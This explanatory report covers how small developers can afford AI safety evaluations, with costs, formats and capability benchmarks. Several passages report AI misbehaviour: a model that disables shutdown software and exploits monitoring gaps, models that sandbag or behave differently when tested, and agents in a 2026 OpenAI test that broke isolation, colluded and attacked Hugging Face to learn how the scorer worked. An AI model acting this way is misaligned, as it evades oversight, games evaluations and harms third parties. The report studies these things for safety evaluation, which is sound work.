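# Affordable safety evaluation for AI developers with small budgets

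## What is a safety evaluation, and which developers struggle to pay for one?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, through what it can do or how it tends to behave. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Their abilities emerge in training rather than being specified in advance, so developers find out what they are by testing. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

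Thorough evaluations need specialists, computing power and sometimes human volunteers, and many start-ups, university groups and small laboratories cannot afford all of these. A low-budget developer is any organisation that trains, fine-tunes (trains further on its own data) or deploys a model and can spend about $1,000 to $100,000 on testing it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests the most a model can do in a hazardous field such as hacking. A developer can set up a practice network, tell the model to break in, and see how far it gets. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives, flatters or oversteps its instructions. To test this on the same network, the developer can give the model a routine job, such as tidying up log files, leave a password where the model can find it, and watch whether the model gets into machines that nobody told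 it to touch. A model can raise concerns in one evaluation but not the other. If it hacks well but never attacks anything unasked, it is still useful to a criminal who asks. A clumsy model that constantly oversteps may do little damage, at least until someone makes it more capable.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a Chinese AI-safety group's tests of how the latest model from the start-up DeepSeek behaves. The group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software intended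 to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

Test results can mislead if a model does less than its best on a capability test or behaves better than usual on an alignment test. Both can happen when a model recognises the test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly recognise tests and act differently in them. Sandbagging means behaving differently or performing worse on purpose because of being tested.

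### Five formats, from cheap to expensive

The cheapest format is a fixed question set, which is a list of questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions are multiple-choice, a short script can score the answers. Anyone can rerun the set on another model and compare the results.

Multiple-choice questions can't test everything that matters, though. Judging whether a reply gives real help with a crime, or gently talks a user into something foolish, requires reading it. In the next format, the tester therefore holds a conversation with the model, and a second AI model, called a judge model, grades the answers. This saves the wages of human graders but adds the judge's mistakes to the result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a safety index of this cheaper kind. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether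 models keep refusing harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Agent tasks cost more. The model takes many steps with tools to reach a goal, as in the practice network above, and the tester has to build an environment where the model can't damage anything real. The tester also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. One attempt can take hundreds of exchanges with the model, while a question set needs one per item.

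In expert red-teaming, people who know a hazardous field spend hours trying to get dangerous output from the model. They can follow up on partial answers and notice when confident-sounding chemistry is wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a version in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their own work and report back in a structured form. Such experts are scarce, and their time is the main expense.

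The last format is a trial that measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the groups do on a task that stands in for the dangerous one. A model may answer every question about a procedure correctly and still not help a novice who cannot follow its advice or could have found it online. Only a trial measures this directly, but trials are slow, and small ones tend to be inconclusive.

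This order of cost is a rule of thumb, because running a large suite of agent tasks on an expensive model can easily cost more than hiring a chemist for an afternoon.

### What makes a test rigorous

A rigorous test measures what it claims to measure, gives the same answer when repeated, draws out what the model can do, states its uncertainty, and leaves enough of a record for others to check. Doing all of this at once is hard. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent.sh, illustrates the difficulty by putting the same models through two very different kinds of test. On standard public tests, two of the three downloadable models came out almost level with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. When the testers then had an AI agent invent new attacks and adapt them to each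 model's weaknesses, all three downloadable models fell far behind Claude.

Part of the reason was that the public tests measured less than their names suggest. They graded only the visible answer, and some of the models refused there while writing out the forbidden material in their reasoning trace, the working notes that a model produces first and that many services also return to the user. A refusal score that leaves out the trace has a validity problem, however many test items it is based on. Public tests also have a second validity problem, because a developer may have trained the model on their items.

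The adaptive attacks were better at elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Too little elicitation produces false negatives, where a dangerous model passes the evaluation. Ubicloud treats even the adaptive results as closer to a lower bound on the number of failures, because a stronger attacker would probably have found more. But the adaptive attacks were less repeatable. Anyone can replay the fixed items, whereas running the attacking agent again would produce different attacks and different failure counts.

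The samples were also small, about a dozen attempts for each model in each area. If each attack works with probability *p*, the chance that twelve out of twelve fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.22. So a model that resists all twelve attacks could have a failure rate of more than one in five. The true rate could be even higher, because the calculation treats the attacks as independent draws from everything an attacker might try, and the agent picked them. Reporting only that a model had "0 failures" omits both the sample size and how the attacks were chosen.

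Outsiders checking a safety evaluation depend on what the developer writes down. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a checklist for reporting them, and found that practice varied considerably between companies. For details too hazardous to publish, the paper suggests giving the full account to an independent third party. It also recommends that developers announce beforehand which results would make them think a model more dangerous. This costs almost nothing and makes a bad score harder to explain away afterwards.

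Passing a safety evaluation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers the science too new for outside evaluations to certify one as safe.

### Three kinds of low-budget developer

What a developer can test depends largely on whether it has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. If a company publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and alter it. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights, and customers send text to its servers and get text back. A developer's base model is the model of either kind that it fine-tunes or builds on.

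| Developer | Can examine | Can change | Usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains from scratch | Training data, weights, every intermediate version | Everything | Little, apart from the scale of a large laboratory |
| Fine-tunes a downloadable model | Weights, its own added data | Weights, instructions, filters, tools | The base model's original training data |
| Builds on a hosted model | Inputs and outputs | Instructions, tools, documents, its own filters | Weights, the provider's filters, the timing of updates |

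A developer that trains a model from scratch has a chance to keep dangerous knowledge out of it altogether. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of filtering training data that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training itself, but also discarded many harmless documents. Other work has shown that filtering can substantially reduce a model's knowledge of risky biology, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work.

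A fine-tuner inherits other people's decisions along with the model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden heritage problem, in which the fine-tuner often cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues review research which found that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before. The fine-tuner therefore cannot assume that the base model's published test results still apply, and has to test again.

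A developer who builds on a hosted model tests the model together with anything the provider has added to it. In the Ubicloud study, one provider blocked a few prompts before they reached the model, and the testers had to exclude those prompts. The developer may welcome that protection, but the provider can change it.

A developer that hosts its own model can still withdraw a faulty version after release. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but the copies would stay in use, and anyone who has the weights can switch off external filters and fine-tune the refusals away. So for a small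 laboratory that publishes weights, only tests done before release can prevent harm, and they should cover how others might modify the model.

### What developers publish about their tests

Open-weight developers usually describe a model in a model card, a page of documentation that goes with the download. Chae and colleagues analysed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face as of January 2026. They found that 99.6% of the models had a card and 75.2% had what the paper counts as safety-specific fields. But the analysis searched for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so it can count a one-line warning as well as a test result. Many safety sections contained little beyond such warnings and didn't explain how anyone had tested the model or how it had failed. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest.

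*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that a similar share, about 65%, addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. The research firm SemiAnalysis applied a stricter standard, counting only published safety results that a reader could match to a specific model. Of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, 31 (3.6%) had such results, and only nine of those had them out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests and kept the results private.

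The samples differ, so the fall from 75% to 3.6% should not be read as a single trend. Much of it probably comes from the difference between mentioning safety and reporting a test. Lack of money cannot fully explain the missing reports, since Alibaba and Tencent are among the nine. None of these counts sorts developers by budget, so the share of small developers that run any tests is unknown.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, looking for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights: filtering of training data, training that resists tampering, tests of the model after tampering, staged release, and ways to trace copies. The documentation for LLaDA-8B, from the academic group GSAI-ML, mentions none of them, and neither does the documentation for DeepSeek-R1, from a much larger developer. The documentation for IBM's Granite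 3.3 has a section on data but nothing on the other four. Only OpenAI reported tests after tampering, in a separate paper for which it deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful. Developers may have used safeguards they didn't document. The survey also leaves out ordinary tests, such as question sets on refusal, and LLaDA's makers may have run some of those.

### Why a small budget need not mean a small risk

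Developers with little money can still make harmful models, because a developer that fine-tunes a large open-weight model pays only for the last step of training but gets the abilities of the whole model. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a biology score close to that of a closed frontier model. A firm that builds on a hosted model may also have a very large number of users. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy models without building them.

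*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a January 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, looks at models that really are small. They have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), and many run on consumer hardware. Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average on six general benchmarks. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained towards the test, but the same trend appeared on each of the six benchmarks separately.

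Puri then estimated how much computing hardware a harmful campaign using such models would need. The estimates start from past cases, including a Brexit disinformation campaign of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign down into the texts, images and voice clips it would need, measured the computing work for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions to get a range. For every campaign, a single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the range. Ten V100s, which cost some thousands of dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign's upper estimate.

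This shows only that the computing power is cheap. Puri concedes that the evidence is incomplete on whether a small model's output would be good enough to fool or persuade anyone, but cites two relevant experiments. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In the other, people spotted faked photographs of faces only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The worry looks well founded for propaganda and fraud. The simulations did not cover biological weapons, so they don't support a similar claim there.

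Puri also calculated the computing power needed for ordinary work, including protein-structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls. Each job needed more than the harmful campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block this legitimate work. One alternative Puri discusses is to test what each model can do, though good capability tests, Puri notes, take substantial technical expertise to build and go out of date quickly.

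## What does a safety evaluation cost, and where does the money go?

A safety evaluation can cost anything from twenty cents to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A developer can estimate the bill in advance with a simple formula:

cost = *N* × *k* × (*x* × *p*<sub>in</sub> + *y* × *p*<sub>out</sub>) + grading + computing + set-up labour + expert time

*N* is the number of items or tasks, and *k* is how many times the developer runs each one. The bracketed term is the price of one attempt. Companies that host models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. *x* and *y* are the numbers of input and output tokens in one attempt, and *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are their prices. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same expression for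 the token cost of a task.

A developer that runs a downloaded model on rented chips pays by the hour instead. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $0.69.

### Two worked examples

If a model answers 400 questions of 300 tokens each and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, one pass uses 120,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the pass costs 0.12 × $2 + 0.4 × $10 = $4.24. Using the same model to grade the answers, reading 1,800 tokens and writing 300 for each, adds $2.64.

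An agent test costs more, mostly because the model has to reread the whole history at every step. Suppose a test has 50 tasks of 30 steps each. Each task begins with 3,000 tokens of instructions, and every step adds 1,000 more, half from the model and half from its tools. By the last step, the model reads 32,000 tokens. Over the whole task it reads 525,000 tokens and writes 15,000, which costs $1.05 + $0.15 = $1.20 on Sonnet 5.5, or $60 for all 50 tasks.

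The table repeats both calculations for two OpenAI models, leaving out the cost of grading. It uses OpenAI's September 2026 list price for GPT-6 Luna, a very cheap model, and the price in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) for OpenAI's strongest public model.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 400 questions, once | 50 agent tasks, once | 50 agent tasks, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
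| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.21 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4.24 | $60 | $300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16.96 | $240 | $1,200 |

Discounts can lower these figures a lot. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need immediate answers, which suits question sets. Caching saves more for agents. Anthropic stores the history the model has already read and, on Sonnet 5.5, charges a tenth of the input price to read it again. Storing each new piece adds a 25% surcharge, but the $1.20 task still falls to about $0.33.

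Published costs for agent safety tests are in the same range. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, reports an average of $40.76 for 50 attempts at a coding task with a second model monitoring the work, or about $0.82 per attempt. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, budgets about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once on nine models with two scaffolds, or about $0.79 per attempt. Ordinary coding tasks cost between $0.10 and $0.55 each in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026).

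Dollar figures are easy to get wrong, though. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, puts the cost of about 1,000 attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 at $500. The paper's own token counts and prices give $1,050, while the same token counts at Anthropic's listed prices give $350. If a developer publishes its token counts, readers can recalculate the cost, even after prices change.

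### What agent benchmarks have cost

The most complete public accounts of evaluation costs are for capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model codes, browses the web or does science. Most of these aren't safety tests, but a safety test in the same format should cost about the same to run.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), from the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, uses later data from the leaderboard to calculate the cost range for each benchmark. The table below adds PaperBench, a separate test from OpenAI.

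| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31–$180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2–$510 |
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12–$625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
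| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

A developer with one model to test would pay far less than $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800.

Some of the spread within each row comes from the price of the model. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The way a developer sets up the agent also affects the cost. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations by Exgentic, which found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

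Spending more did not reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, and one that cost $1,686 scored 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning effort. The extra effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

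Developers pay for every token, including those an agent spends looping or trying to recover from a crashed browser. Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs from three benchmarks and found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crash or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some models also worked better with one scaffold than another, so an expensive model in the wrong scaffold could score lower than a cheap one in the right scaffold.

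The results support trying a second scaffold, or fixing a broken tool, before paying for a more expensive run. They don't show that a safety tester can spend as little as possible, since agents that used more tokens tended to score higher on six of the nine benchmarks. The "high" reasoning setting also allowed the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of a much larger allowance.

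### Why repeats multiply the bill

The $40,000 covered one run of each combination of model and benchmark. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, because an agent starts every attempt from the beginning and every step costs money again.

Evaluators repeat runs because an agent's results can vary from one run to the next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran identical agent configurations several times on four tasks. In 42% of cases, a configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. Even among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, more than came from differences between configurations. A developer that compares two versions of its model on one run each could easily mistake random variation for a real difference.

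Hugging Face gives another example from TAU-bench, where performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass all eight on fewer than 2% of tasks (0.6<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.017). So it must have been dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on others, and it's impossible to tell which from a single run.

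In a dangerous-capability evaluation, one success may be enough to matter. If a model can break into a practice network one time in ten, a test with a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing that ability. A test with eight independent attempts costs eight times as much and still has a 43% chance of missing it.

### Grading, computing and set-up

Grading sometimes costs more than the tokens used by the tested model. In PaperBench, those tokens cost about $8,000, and grading with o3-mini, a cheap judge model, adds $1,320. Grading with o1, a stronger judge, would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all twenty, about twice the cost of the tested model's tokens.

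Computing adds most to the cost when the agent has to train its own models. MLE-Bench, in which agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, needs 1,800 hours on a data-centre chip. Hugging Face estimates that this costs $2,700, about half of the $5,500 total. Few tests that a small developer would run involve training. Rented machines accounted for only $1.27 of the $40.76 cost of *ORBIT*'s run.

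Set-up labour is easier to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person a week, and they built shared software that cut this to hours. Writing new agent tasks takes much longer. *AgentSynth* (2025) cites a benchmark whose makers spent 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. At that rate, 50 tasks would take 857 hours and cost about $21,000 at $25 an hour, the paper's figure for graduate students. Running those tasks five times on Sonnet 5.5 would cost $300. A small developer should therefore use existing tasks wherever it can.

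AI models can now draft new tasks cheaply. SecProbe's agents wrote a security task based on a whole code repository for about $0.64. That price covers only model usage, and a person should still check that the task works and measures the right thing.

Published costs often leave out labour. The dollar figures in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and defending computer systems, exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. A budget also has to cover runs that are left out of the published results. *ORBIT*'s experiments cost $7,974 in all, including some that the paper doesn't report. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one scaffold's runs when they found that the scaffold contained examples from the test and discarded its results.

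A spending cap limits how much each attempt can cost. *Beyond Success Rate* stops any attempt that reaches the cap and counts it as a failure. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer should report how many attempts reached the cap, because a low cap can make a capable model look harmless.

### What tests with people cost

Public prices for expert red-teaming are hard to find. The closest available figures are for outside audits of leading AI companies, which cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that the most basic kind would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. A small developer could instead hire three specialists to each spend two eight-hour days trying to misuse a model, which would cost $7,200 at an assumed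 $150 an hour.

Human baselines, which measure how well people do on the same tasks for comparison with the model, also take expert time. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the non-profit evaluator METR, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The chips for one pass by a model cost between $140 and $840.

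Trials of how much a model helps novices need even more people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had access to a biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of the participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, so the trial took at least 128 × 35 × 4 = 17,920 hours of their time. Paying participants $20 an hour for that time would cost about $358,000, before staff, equipment and materials.

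Even this trial left much uncertainty. Only nine people completed the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. The results are compatible with AI help making completion anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, which suggests some benefit. A small developer running a smaller version of the trial could not expect a clear answer.

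Some researchers have run shorter or simpler studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used a task of about three days, in which participants had to insert a gene into bacteria. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming tasks instead of laboratory work. That saves money, but it can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work by hand.

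Talent may be a bigger obstacle than money. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an account by one of the people who helped run the 153-person trial, says that the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of talent, especially of people who can run the operations. This is another reason for small developers to leave these trials to specialist groups.

### A $400,000 inquiry

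An investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in tokens alone. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test on tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which they did not have to pay for.

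Most of the difficulty came from the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also ran their own experiments.

Small developers rarely need this kind of work, because they seldom run so many agents at once or let them work for so long. In the worked example above, running 50 tasks five times produces 250 transcripts of about 32,000 tokens each. Sonnet 5.5 could read all of them for about $16, plus the cost of its output, and a person could check the most worrying ones in an afternoon. The exception is a developer that deploys many agents with shared tools, because reviewing each transcript separately could miss what the agents do together.

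### Costs that rise and costs that fall

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) writes that thoroughly testing the newest abilities is becoming more expensive, perhaps costing millions of dollars a year, because recent models do better the more computing they use. But the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability is falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Cottier is unsure whether it will keep falling at the same speed.

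In an early example of the rising cost, *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. The reasoning model produced eight times as many tokens, and the rest of the 25-fold difference came mainly from its higher price per token.

Prices per token have since fallen, even for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 in November. The cheapest models have fallen faster. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna's successor costs half that. Frontier testing is still expensive because the tasks are long and models attempt them many times.

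For most small developers, the falling price matters more. They usually work with models whose abilities are no longer new, which they can test with question sets and fairly short agent tasks. Even at the slowest rate in Cottier's range, a $300 agent test would cost about $33 a year later on a newer model of the same ability. Sharing results and shortening tests can reduce the cost further. The falling price matters less to a developer that builds on the newest hosted model and gives it day-long jobs, because its tests have to include some day-long jobs too.

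Neither trend lowers the cost of people's time, so as token prices fall, a small developer will spend a larger share of its budget on setting up tests, reading transcripts and paying experts.

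## Which dangerous-capability tests can be run cheaply?

A developer with a small budget can run some dangerous-capability tests in biology and chemistry, hacking, and automated AI research, often for less than $50. The hope is to use these tests for screening, so that if a model does badly, the developer can skip the more expensive tests. This was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it now works for few general-purpose models because even fairly small ones tend to do well.

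### Biology and chemistry

The cheapest public test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on hacking. They test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The set excludes questions that would themselves help an attacker, so anyone can download it.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest should score *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 science questions in the same format. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, got 44.0% of the chemistry questions right, so by this formula it could answer about a quarter of them without guessing. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% right, which corresponds to nearly three-quarters.

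The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with an image, on troubleshooting failed experiments, which takes more than textbook knowledge. The model has to pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing is nearly useless. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them, according to an organiser's account of the 153-novice laboratory trial (METR, 2026).

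LAB-Bench uses about 2,400 multiple-choice questions to test more ordinary research skills, such as reading figures, following protocols and working with DNA sequences. OpenAI uses a harder version of the protocol questions without the answer options. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex got 43.8% right, compared with 54% for human experts.

Both question sets are cheap to run because others have already paid to write them. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. The novice trial cost $1.9 million. A small developer can get both sets of questions for free, though it has to ask the virology test's makers for access.

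Newer tests use messier material. In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Someone making a weapon would also have to interpret ambiguous results and choose the next experiment, though neither test is about weapons.

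### What trials with people have found

Early trials tested only planning. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (*p* = 0.64). The models dated from summer 2023.

The much larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in mid-2025 also found no significant benefit on its main measure. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

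*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that a lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, explains less of the novices' failure than it first seemed. The paper draws on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task included a step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces, and according to the notebooks only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt. Of those 33, 29 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

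Bad advice explains part of the disappointing result in the 2025 trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't cite the trial as evidence that a current model is harmless.

None of this settles how much AI helps people who already know some biology. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that users with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In a planning trial with 33 participants that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with its model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of their plans was fully workable.

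### Hacking

WMDP's 1,987 hacking questions are the cheapest option here too. They were hard enough when the set appeared that GPT-4 got only about 55% right. Easier sets are nearly useless because they can't separate models that are good at hacking from models that are bad at it. Jin and colleagues gave 75 public multiple-choice questions on hacking to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and all three, even GPT-3.5-Turbo, got at least 98.7%.

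Cybench costs more to run but is closer to real hacking. Its 40 tasks come from hacking competitions and require the agent to break into a program or server to find a hidden string of text. The human baseline for each task is the time the fastest team took, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best agents working unaided could solve only tasks with a baseline of 11 minutes or less. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks when given 30 attempts at each.

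In a full hacking evaluation, specialists build a realistic network and try several scaffolds. It is the only one of these hacking tests that still leaves much room to measure the strongest models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a hacking evaluation that the security company Irregular did before the release of Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model.

### Automated AI research

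This field makes little use of question sets. The cheapest useful test is CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. In December 2025, the benchmark's maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After they corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

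RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, has a better human baseline. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. These results are old, and current agents can work productively for much longer.

The most expensive approach is again a trial with people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active work making a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the difference between the two models, not the total effect of either.

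The table gives a rough cost for one run of each test. The figures for WMDP, the two biology question sets and Cybench use the costs per question and per task worked out earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Hard hacking tasks can run much longer than the 30 steps assumed in those calculations.

| Field | Cheapest | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | WMDP, 1,681 questions: $18 | Virology Capabilities Test: $3 plus images; LAB-Bench: $25 | Eight-week laboratory trial: $1.9 million |
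| Hacking | WMDP, 1,987 questions: $21 | Cybench, 40 tasks: $48 | Three specialists for two days: $7,200 |
| AI research | CORE-Bench Hard, 45 papers: $2–$510 | RE-Bench, 7 tasks: $140–$840 for chips | Trial with researchers: at least eight hours of each person's time |

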